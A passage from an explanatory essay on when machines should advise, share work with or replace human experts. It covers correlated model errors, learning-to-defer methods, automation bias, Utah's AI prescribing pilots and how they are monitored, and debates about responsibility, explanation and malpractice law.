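Using programs from different companies may not avoid monoculture, because their errors can still be similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, switching supplier may therefore do less to make errors independent.

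The team also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms' preferences were random and independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. But firms with good judgement would also agree to reject unsuitable people, so not all of these exclusions are errors.

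The choice of baseline affects other results too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, where error is the forecast minus the outcome. The errors of two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, because both face the same outcomes. Some of the reported correlation therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that, in general, any measurement of monoculture depends on how one expects independent models to behave and on which models and questions one includes.

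The evidence is clearer for copies of a single model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies are equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. Their errors have a correlation of 0.68, so the variance formula gives the same figure, $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.68) \approx 1.4$. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%).

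Different models can also repeatedly make errors about the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that when a model gets worse, a disproportionate share of its new errors are on cases that other models already get wrong. A person misjudged by one model may therefore get little help from trying another.

### When one fix can reach every copy

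Human errors are correlated too. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, fog affects every driver on a road, and five people drove past the same stopped school bus in Austin on the morning that a Waymo did. No real profession has experts as independent as those in the table above. Still, people may differ from one another more than models do. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

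Engineers can correct every copy of a system at once, whereas 100 human experts must each learn to avoid a mistake, and some will forget. A shared fault may also be easier to notice because it produces many similar incidents. These advantages help most when the fault causes minor incidents early and engineers correctly identify its cause. They help less when the first incident is a catastrophe or the correction is incomplete, as Waymo's school-bus fix may have been.

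Updates can also spread faults, as the release behind the school-bus violations did. A company can reduce this risk by installing each release in a few cars first and watching the results. That precaution won't catch a fault that appears only in rare conditions, because every car may be running the same software by the time those conditions occur.

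## How decisions can be divided between machine and expert

A hospital doesn't have to give every case to a machine or every case to an expert. It can let the machine decide some cases and refer the rest, which treats abstaining as one of the machine's possible actions. Suppose 90% of cases are routine and 10% are unusual, with these error rates:

| | Routine cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
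| Machine | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Expert | 6% | 10% | 6.4% |
| Machine for routine cases, expert for unusual ones | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |

The machine makes fewer errors than the expert overall, but the expert is better at unusual cases. If every unusual case went to the expert and all others to the machine, errors would fall from 380 to 280 per 10,000 cases.

Real routing is imperfect. If only half the unusual cases reach the expert, along with a tenth of the routine ones, the error rate is

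$$0.81 \times 2\% + 0.09 \times 6\% + 0.05 \times 20\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 3.66\%$$

Most of the gain is now lost. The expert handles 1,400 of every 10,000 cases to prevent 14 errors, or 100 cases per error prevented, compared with 10 under perfect routing. If asking the expert costs more than a hundredth as much as an error, the hospital would do better to let the machine decide every case.

Sending an unusual case to the expert lowers the chance of error by 10 percentage points, and sending a routine one raises it by 4. A referral therefore reduces errors only if the case has at least a 29% chance of being unusual. In the imperfect example, 36% of the referred cases are unusual, so the referrals reduce errors only slightly.

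### Learning to defer

The simplest way to divide cases is to send the expert those in which the machine's confidence is below a threshold. This rule ignores how accurate the expert is. The machine is wrong about 20% of the unusual cases, so if the expert were wrong about 25% of them, the machine should keep them, however low its confidence.

Madras and colleagues proposed *learning to defer* in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Their method includes the expert's decisions in the loss that the machine is trained to reduce, so the machine can learn which cases the expert handles better. In tests with simulated decision-makers, the method was more accurate than referring cases by confidence alone, whatever the share of cases referred. The best versions also outperformed both the decision-maker and a classifier working alone.

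*Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the loss from deferring as a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed cost of asking, $\beta$. If every error has a loss of 1, the machine should act when

$$1 - \max_s P(s \mid o) < P(\text{expert wrong} \mid o) + \beta$$

The machine should defer to the expert when its own chance of error is greater than the expert's chance of error plus a penalty for asking. Suppose the machine's chance of error is 30% and the expert's on the same case is 20%. The machine should defer if the penalty is 0.05, because 0.30 is more than 0.25, but act if the penalty is 0.15, because 0.30 is less than 0.35.

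Nobody knows the expert's chance of error on a given case, so the machine has to learn it from examples. Mozannar and Sontag showed how in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), using only a sample of the expert's past decisions. They add "defer" to the list of labels and train the network with

$$-\log p_{\text{true label}} - [\text{expert right}] \times \log p_{\text{defer}}$$

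where the bracket is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. Say that a scan has a 70% chance of showing a benign growth and a 30% chance of showing a malignant one, and that the expert gets such scans right 80% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the network's outputs are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, which makes them 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" is highest, so the expert gets the scan. With an expert who is right only 60% of the time, the outputs become 44%, 19% and 38%, and the machine answers "benign".

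With enough data and a flexible enough network, this loss leads to the best possible routing when consulting the expert carries no penalty. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how the theory has since grown to cover several experts at once, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who change. A hospital still needs many records of how its own doctors did on cases with known answers, and it has the fewest records for unusual cases. Distribution shift can also make a machine overconfident about the cases it should refer, as cloud did to the satellite-image classifiers.

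### Experts who receive a machine's advice

In most hospitals and courts that use these programs, the machine gives advice on every case and the expert decides, instead of each handling separate cases. The pair might do better than either alone, since each has some information that the other lacks.

In experiments, people working with a machine have on average performed worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found an average gap of 0.23 standard deviations in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare results from different tasks. Working together helped in tasks where people were better than the machine, but hurt in tasks where the machine was better.

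Most of those experiments used older kinds of program. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers between people using AI and people working alone. People using AI did 0.53 standard deviations better on average. But in the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people using AI scored an average of 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working separately. The results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average helps much in predicting a particular hospital's results.

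Choosing the better of two scores after seeing them also raises that baseline slightly, because the higher score probably owed a little to luck. If human and machine were equally good and each average came from 50 independent results, this would account for only about 0.08 of the 0.35 gap.

The 10,000 patients in the previous section show how advice can produce this pattern. The expert misjudged 600 of them and the machine 400. They disagreed on 700 (assuming yes-or-no answers), and the machine was right in 450 of those. An expert who always accepted the machine's answer would make 400 errors. One who accepted it in a random half of the disagreements would make 500, fewer than the expert alone but more than the machine alone. To make fewer errors than the machine, the expert has to keep their own answer a greater number of times when the machine is wrong than when it is right, even though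 it is right in most disagreements.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a program's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their readings, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated the two as independent evidence even though both were based on the same image. For example, if a radiologist and a program each start from even odds of disease and reach 80% because of the same shadow, the combined probability should still be about 80%, but treating them as independent gives 94%. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the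 program, not both.

Recent trials are more favourable to advice, but they also differ in what they compare. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The Nairobi clinicians whose notes a language model checked also made fewer errors, but that study did not test the model alone. In Bean and colleagues' study, members of the public using the models did far worse than the models did alone.

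MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, is the closest of these to routing, because the program's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan. Its good results are consistent with *AutoAnalysis*, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They warn that this is only an association, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

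### Over-reliance and algorithm aversion

An expert can follow a machine too readily or not readily enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested for the first error by telling 27 radiologists that an AI had rated each mammogram in a series. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the supposed AI was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. These radiologists could read mammograms, so the wrong ratings must have changed what many of them saw or were willing to report.

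Training doesn't seem to prevent people from following a machine's wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave physicians in Pakistan 20 hours of instruction in using AI, then asked 44 of them to diagnose six written cases with a language model's advice. Half the physicians received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the other half. A good model would make errors far less often, so the study measures how physicians respond to wrong advice, not how often they would receive it.

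The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example of how well business students would do, and could earn money if the forecasts were accurate. Those who had watched the model forecast, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human. People seem to forgive a human's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

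Logg, Minson and Moore found something close to the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Both findings can be true, because Logg's participants generally had not seen the algorithm fail. People may therefore trust a new tool too much until they see it make a mistake, and too little afterwards.

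The same doctor can also make both errors, accepting a wrong suggestion about a difficult scan and rejecting a correct one about an easy scan. Telling doctors to trust the program more, or less, would correct one error and worsen the other. They need evidence about which of its answers to doubt, such as a calibrated probability for each case.

### When a machine is reliable enough to stop watching

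In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that people who supervise a machine that rarely fails have little to do, so their attention drifts and they come to assume that the machine is right. Supervisors stay alert when a machine fails often, and a machine that almost never fails hardly needs supervision. The danger lies with machines in between, which are reliable enough that people stop checking them but still fail often enough to need checking. The authors conclude that, with some exceptions, nobody should use such tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task.

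Making a machine more accurate can let more errors through if its supervisor becomes less vigilant. Suppose a machine is wrong in 1% of cases and its supervisor catches 90% of the errors, so 1 error per 1,000 cases gets through. Engineers then halve the machine's error rate to 0.5%. If the supervisor relaxes and catches only half the errors, 2.5 per 1,000 cases get through.

This can only happen if the supervisor was already doing a good job. A supervisor who caught 40% of the first machine's errors would have let 6 per 1,000 through, and the improved machine makes only 5 per 1,000 even without a supervisor.

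There is good evidence that people miss more when there is less to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) what happened when volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered images:

| Images containing a target | Targets missed | Misses per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The middle column supports Zerilli and colleagues' premise. But if we treat the targets as a machine's errors, the last column goes against their conclusion, because the number of unnoticed errors fell steadily as errors became rarer. The volunteers grew less vigilant, but not enough to offset the drop in errors.

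However, their task required them to look at every image. The Uber operator in Tempe was not looking at the road, and she would have had only a second or two to act if she had been. The argument is strongest for this kind of job, in which the supervisor has nothing to do until an emergency and then must take over immediately. It is much weaker for MASAI, where each radiologist still had a scan to read and a report to write, and where the trial found no sign that cancers were missed more often.

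Zerilli and colleagues' preferred remedy is to give people and machines different parts of the work, so that nobody's job is only to watch. Waymo does something similar. Its cars request advice from a remote assistant when they need it, though the assistant can still give the wrong answer, as one did in Austin. A doctor who gets only the hard cases also stays busy, but may lose the skills that routine cases maintain.

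### Utah's prescribing pilots

Since January 2026, Utah has let the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The state can waive some of its licensing rules for companies testing new technology. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians were to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewals were sent, and the next 1,000 after they were sent. The system would then work alone, referring a request to a clinician only when its own rules required it.

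In the first months, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to physicians, for reasons such as a missing laboratory test or a new symptom. ICT&amp;health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that the physicians judged 69% of the referrals appropriate. If they thought the rest unnecessary, about 9% of all requests were referred needlessly. Such referrals waste doctors' time but are a fairly safe kind of mistake.

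Cases that the system renewed but should have referred matter more. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. The company prefers a figure of 97%, which is the share that *either* a first or a second physician found appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This measure is generous because a second opinion can only raise it. Two physicians who each rejected 9% of renewals at random would produce 99% agreement by this measure. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the system and had safety concerns, according to data that Nonalgorithmic cites from the public radio station KUER.

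The same data show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September, so physicians still handled most of them. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah brought in outside evaluators for its health pilots in October.

A second company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot on October 5, 2026, in which an AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and photograph their faces, and the system chooses from a list of approved creams and other topical treatments. Anything taken by mouth goes to a clinician. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review every decision after the fact for about the next 500. After that, they check a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial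 Prescriptions* (2026).

The published accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as promising a monthly review of a 10% sample, plus a review of every case involving a side effect or a referral to a clinician. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and states that the waiver is not an endorsement.

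### What a sample of prescriptions can detect

One hundred patients without a serious adverse event is weak evidence of safety. By the same arithmetic as for fatal crashes, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 0.6% after 500 such patients. Serious reactions to acne creams should be much rarer than that. If the system caused a serious reaction in one of every 1,000 patients, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients.

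The agreement target is a better test, but 100 cases are too few to apply it precisely. A system that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run has a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. A system with a long-run rate of 96%, roughly what Nolla says it achieved before launch, has a 21% chance of missing the target. A system at 90% would pass only 6% of the time, so the first stage would usually catch one that weak. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser also points to more than 10,000 cases tested beforehand. Those cases can give a much more precise average, provided they resemble the patients who now sign up.

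Sampling has to do a different job in the last stage, which is to notice if the system gets worse, perhaps after a software update. Suppose it issues 250 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 25 of them. The physician normally disagrees with 4%, or one a week, and raises an alarm after finding four or more in the same week:

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of an alarm each week |
|---|---|
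| 4% (normal) | 1.7% |
| 8% | 14% |
| 20% | 77% |

The alarm would go off within a week or two of a sudden collapse in quality. If the error rate only doubled, the alarm would take about seven weeks on average, and the system would have issued about 1,800 prescriptions in the meantime. Adding up results over several weeks would catch a small change sooner.

A sample of this size is unlikely to catch rare, serious errors. If one prescription in 5,000 were dangerous, the system would issue two or three a year, and the physician would have a 23% chance of seeing at least one. Nolla's plan to review every reported side effect helps, as long as the patient notices the harm and connects it with the treatment. The company could also check more of the cases in which the system was unsure, but it would have to keep some of the sample random, since that is the only way to find mistakes the system made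 with high confidence.

All these figures are valid only if the physician spots every error in the sample. A physician who has just read hundreds of acceptable prescriptions will probably miss some errors, for the reasons Wolfe and colleagues found. Airports address this problem by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans that baggage screeners check, which keeps the screeners alert and measures how much they miss. A pilot program could similarly include a few deliberately wrong prescriptions that never reach a patient.

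Even an alert reviewer can't catch an error that the record doesn't reveal. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found nothing in Doctronic's public materials to show that its system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. A physician who later reviews the same questionnaire lacks the same data, and may approve a renewal that a recent blood test would have ruled out.

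## Whether a more accurate machine should replace the expert

Suppose a hospital's program makes fewer errors than its doctors. The hospital is considering replacement, which means letting the program's decision stand with no doctor deciding the individual case. The argument for replacement has five premises:

1. The decision exists to secure good outcomes.
2. The machine secures better outcomes than the expert on average.
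3. The advantage found in tests holds where the machine will be used.
4. Adding a human does not improve the result.
5. No weightier reason favours a human decision.

If all five premises are true, the machine should decide. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which premise is false, and the answer may differ between reading a scan and sentencing a prisoner.

Millar and Kerr, in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, defend much of this argument. They call a machine an "expert robot" when strong evidence shows that it consistently performs a well-defined set of expert tasks with better results than the average human expert. Under evidence-based medicine, a pharmacist should recommend whichever drug works best against a fever. Millar and Kerr think the same reasoning favours giving expert tasks to an expert robot, and they call this "the normative pull of evidence".

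Their definition assumes that the machine performs better on average, so a hospital still has to verify this for any actual program. The average expert is also a fairly low benchmark, since a few judges did better than the bail algorithm.

### What the decision is for

In *How Should AI Be Developed, Validated, and Implemented in Patient Care?*, Anderson and Anderson (2019) consider a program that looks for cancer cells in images of tissue, which is normally a pathologist's job. They argue that if the program became virtually perfect while people lagged far behind, it could replace pathologists at this task and free them for other work. The cancer is either there or not, and they think patients care only about whether the program finds it.

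The premise about good outcomes seems right for that job. It is less clearly right for choosing the treatment that follows, because two patients with the same slow-growing tumour may reasonably choose differently between surgery and waiting. A program can estimate the results of each option, but it needs the patient's view of how bad each would be.

It matters who imposes a criminal sentence, because a court condemns an offence on behalf of a community and is supposed to listen to the defendant first. Even if a program could predict perfectly what a wise judge would impose, nobody able to understand a plea for mercy would have heard the defendant. Bail requires both a prediction of whether the defendant will return to court and a value judgment about how much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted.

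### An advantage at which task?

Anderson and Anderson's example uses real figures from a Google study, in which a program found 92.4% of tumours and a human found 73.2%. They point out that the human figure came from one pathologist reading one set of slides, so it may be a poor guide to how well a particular hospital's staff detect tumours. They still conclude that using the program seems advisable.

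That is reasonable for an aid, but these figures don't support replacing the pathologist. The program raised about eight false alarms per slide, which Anderson and Anderson call negligible because each slide is divided into 100,000 patches. A pathologist can check eight marks quickly. But if the program decided alone, and its false alarms were spread fairly evenly, it would diagnose cancer in nearly every healthy slide. Engineers could raise its threshold to prevent this, but it would then find fewer than 92.4% of the tumours.

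Tests of a program working alone can also reveal little about its value as an aid. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* compared a program's readings of prostate biopsies with the consensus of 11 unaided pathologists. According to the paper, the results cannot show whether pathologists using the program would become more accurate or work faster.

A hospital can get better evidence by running the program for some months without showing doctors its results, then comparing its judgments and the doctors' with later biopsies. This tests the program on the hospital's own scanners and patients. The method works less well when experts' decisions change the outcomes or determine which outcomes anyone sees, as judges' bail decisions do.

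### When the machine and the expert disagree

Millar and Kerr are most interested in urgent cases, where a doctor has time to disagree with the machine but not to find out why the two disagree. The machine's record justifies deferring to it, even if it turns out to be wrong. If the doctor overrides it and turns out to be right, Millar and Kerr call this *moral luck*, meaning that the good result came from chance rather than from anything that justified the decision beforehand.

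They imagine a machine that is right in nine out of ten such cases and a human who is right in seven. If the answers are yes or no and the errors are independent, then out of 100 cases, only the machine is right in 27 and only the human is right in 7. The machine is therefore right in 27 of the 34 disagreements, or 79%, so a doctor who knows only these figures should defer to it.

But doctors often know something the program doesn't. The patient may have mentioned a drug that the program has no record of, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Millar and Kerr reply that both sides in a disagreement between experts usually think their own evidence is clearly better, so feeling certain doesn't show who is right. Their argument excludes obvious malfunctions, such as IBM's quiz-playing program Watson answering "Toronto" to a clue about an American city.

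Their reply works against confidence without evidence, but a hospital can gather evidence by recording overrides. Suppose doctors have been right in 60% of past disagreements when they cited a drug missing from the program's data. Doctors following evidence-based practice should then override the machine in the next such case, and a good result would not be mere luck. The argument is therefore stronger against a general power to override than against overrides for specified reasons that have worked before.

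The broader question of whether adding a human helps is also disputed. Syrnioti, Polónia and colleagues (2024) write in *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology* that a pathologist working with AI is "generally accepted" as more accurate than either alone. Five radiology societies are more doubtful in a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, which cites the mammography experiment where wrong advice misled even experienced readers. The experiments on human-AI teams mostly support the radiologists' doubts when doctors review every case, but not when doctors take only the cases the machine handles badly.

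### Must the machine explain itself?

The philosopher Alex John London concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that carefully testing a program's accuracy matters more than explaining its output. Many people would object to a machine that cannot give reasons for its decision, but London argues that medicine has never consistently required them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that didn't work.

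Unlike aspirin, which is the same chemical in every hospital, a program can behave differently when the scanner or the patients change. Accuracy can also mislead when the data reflect earlier care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The researchers found the error because they could read that model's rules. They decided against using a more accurate neural network, which might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

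London could answer that the hospital needed a better test, in which the program's predictions determined patients' care. Such a trial would probably have exposed the problem, but patients might have died in it. An explanation can therefore be a safer way to check whether an advantage found in testing will hold in use, even if patients have no separate interest in explanations.

Explanations have a drawback only if they make programs less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that they usually do. She argues that for data with meaningful categories, such as age and criminal record, models that people can understand are often as accurate as opaque ones. She also warns that an explanation generated after an opaque model makes a prediction may not match what the model computed. Understandable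 models are harder to build for raw images, so London's argument is strongest there.

Bjerring and Busch (2021) raise a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*. They argue that a doctor who relies on a black box cannot give patients the understanding they need to make their own choices. This matters more for choosing a treatment than for finding a tumour. A patient deciding about surgery needs to know her chances with and without it and what might change them, though she probably doesn't need to know how a network weighed each pixel.

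### Who answers for an error

Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* in a 2004 paper of the same name. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does because they control it. A program that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias argued that holding either of them responsible may therefore be unfair, and the machine can't be responsible instead.

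Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that if such a weapon attacked surrendering soldiers, it would be unfair to blame its commander, who did not choose the target, or its programmers, if they had warned that it could make mistakes. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

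Nyholm replies in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that machines like driverless cars do not act independently in the way this argument requires. People set the machines' goals, monitor their performance, and can update them or take them out of service, much as a supervisor directs someone else's work. Simpson and Müller suggest in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) treating weapons more like bridges. Society sets a tolerable failure rate, and engineers or officials are to blame if the machine exceeds it. If the machine stays within the limit, there may be nobody to blame for its failures, which Simpson and Müller think can be acceptable.

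These replies fit many real accidents. In Tempe, people at Uber had decided to suppress the car's braking for a second and to put only one operator in the car. A gap in responsibility is more plausible when everyone has been careful and the machine makes one of the errors expected from its tests. But the same gap exists with human experts. A conscientious doctor who misreads an ambiguous scan may have done nothing wrong, although they can at least apologise and explain.

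Millar and Kerr consider what happens when a patient sues over a wrong diagnosis. If a doctor made it, other doctors can testify about whether the reasoning was sound. If the hospital relied on an opaque machine, its only defence may be the machine's track record, which shows why the hospital trusted the machine but not why this patient was misdiagnosed.

Compensation doesn't have to depend on blame. If a machine is wrong about 4% of patients and the average error calls for $5,000 in compensation, a charge of $200 per patient would cover the payments without anyone proving fault. But money cannot replace punishment for someone who acted recklessly, and some victims mainly want a wrongdoer to admit the wrong.

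Reducing harm can therefore conflict with making amends. Suppose an expert makes 600 errors, for which patients can demand an answer from a responsible person, and a machine makes 400, for which they can only get money. Keeping the expert for this reason would mean letting 200 more people come to harm so that all the victims have someone to hold responsible. That is hard to justify, since redress matters only because people have a claim not to be harmed. If the machine made 595 errors, having a person answer for errors might reasonably matter more than preventing five of them. Some of the machine's victims would also have been safe with the expert, which complicates the comparison.

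### Is there a right to a human decision?

European law comes close to recognising a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that another law authorises with safeguards.

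The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible moral grounds for a right to have a human decide in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found them mostly unconvincing. People also make biased and unexplained decisions, so having a human decide doesn't guarantee a fair decision. Huq would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. His proposal protects people from bad machines, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that being judged by a machine is itself disrespectful. That complaint is weak for a blood test but strong for a prison sentence, where another person should arguably have to face what the punishment will do to the prisoner.

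Many people want a human involved. In *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*, a survey about cancer diagnosis, respondents mostly supported AI that assisted doctors under human oversight, and one asked for "a human face". Respondents also often mentioned that doctors make mistakes. The preference for human involvement can affect outcomes, even though it doesn't establish a right to it. If a program detects 90% of cancers and radiologists detect 85%, the program's advantage disappears when about 1 in 18 people skip screening because they distrust it.

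Letting each patient choose would meet much of this demand, since a patient who prefers a doctor to a more accurate machine mostly bears the risk herself. Drivers have a weaker claim to choose, because pedestrians and other drivers share the risk. Someone can also have a right to appeal to a person without having a right to have a person make the original decision. But people rarely appeal decisions in their favour, so appeals would correct wrongful detentions and miss wrongful releases.

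### How malpractice law could force replacement

American malpractice law may leave a hospital little choice about adopting a better machine. It requires doctors to meet a *standard of care*, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would do in the same situation. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once a program is demonstrably better at a diagnosis, this standard will require doctors to use it.

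The law has changed in this way before. In 1910, a court in Washington State held that failing to take an X-ray was not enough for a directed verdict of negligence. By 1928, an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could support a claim, and by 1961 the duty to X-ray injuries was well established. Courts can also accept new technology too readily. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths and brain damage. Later studies undermined that prediction, but juries kept finding against doctors.

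The same pressure discourages useful overrides. Suppose a doctor has good reason to think that she is 60% likely to be right and the machine wrong. Overriding it is better for the patient, but leaves a 40% chance that she will be wrong and face a lawsuit in which the machine's record counts against her. The machine's answer is more likely to be wrong, but if she accepts it, the machine's record will help to excuse her.

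Froomkin and colleagues worry most about the long-term effects. If programs take over a specialty, fewer doctors will train in it, leaving fewer people to label the images that future programs learn from. A sharper scanner, for example, might require a new set of labelled images. An old program can sometimes label them if patients have both the old and new kinds of image taken. This is easy with photographs of skin, but with CT scans it exposes patients to extra radiation.

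The danger is greater if programs also choose treatments. Suppose a program always mistakes one disease for another, so every patient with the first disease gets the wrong treatment. The records will contain no patients with that disease who got the right treatment, so retraining the program on those records would not reveal the mistake. This resembles the problem of selective labels in bail, except that the program's decisions, rather than judges', determine which outcomes anyone can see.

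Froomkin and colleagues would change the standard of care to require a machine plus meaningful review by a doctor. They admit that this would be expensive, might put care out of reach for some patients, and would let doctors overrule some correct diagnoses. These drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefits if doctors' reviews make today's results worse and the training-data problem is still only a prediction. They argue that the problem will arise but don't measure it, and it has probably become less serious since large pretrained networks reduced the need for labelled images. Biopsies and follow-up can also supply correct labels without an expert's opinion.

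A more limited remedy is to have doctors read a random sample of cases without seeing the program's answer. In a hospital with 100,000 scans a year, a 2% sample would provide 2,000 comparisons, and the more accurate program could still make the decisions. Randomised trials could test different treatments. But 2,000 scans would give only a few radiologists enough practice to maintain their skills. Froomkin and colleagues also discuss taxing diagnostic programs to pay for a small group of experts, which would preserve some skill without requiring a doctor in every case.

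### A colonoscopy study of lost skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) tested whether doctors get worse at a task after a machine starts helping them. Four centres in Poland introduced a program for spotting growths in the bowel at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether a colonoscopy used the program. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the program's introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

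Before the program arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not eliminate the fall.

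But doctors were not randomly assigned to be exposed to the program, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with the program. Busier doctors may have examined patients less carefully, or the new patients may have been healthier. The detection rate with the program was about 25%, which is also lower than the rate before the program was introduced. Either the doctors lost so much skill in three months that even the program's help couldn't make up for it, or something else lowered the rates with and without the program. The study is a good reason to monitor doctors' skill, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lost because of the program.

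Training new experts may be harder than maintaining the skill of existing ones. In *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, people involved in planning an AI system for pathology asked how junior pathologists would learn if the program handled all the straightforward cases. They noted that trainees need experience examining whole slides, not only the areas a program has flagged.

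Loss of skill doesn't by itself show that experts should keep deciding. Few people regret that pharmacists can no longer make every medicine by hand. Losing a skill matters if the machine might fail or need checking, because someone must then be able to take over. It can also make later comparisons misleading. If doctors get worse because they rely on a program, the program's lead will grow even if the program never improves.

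### The cost of waiting

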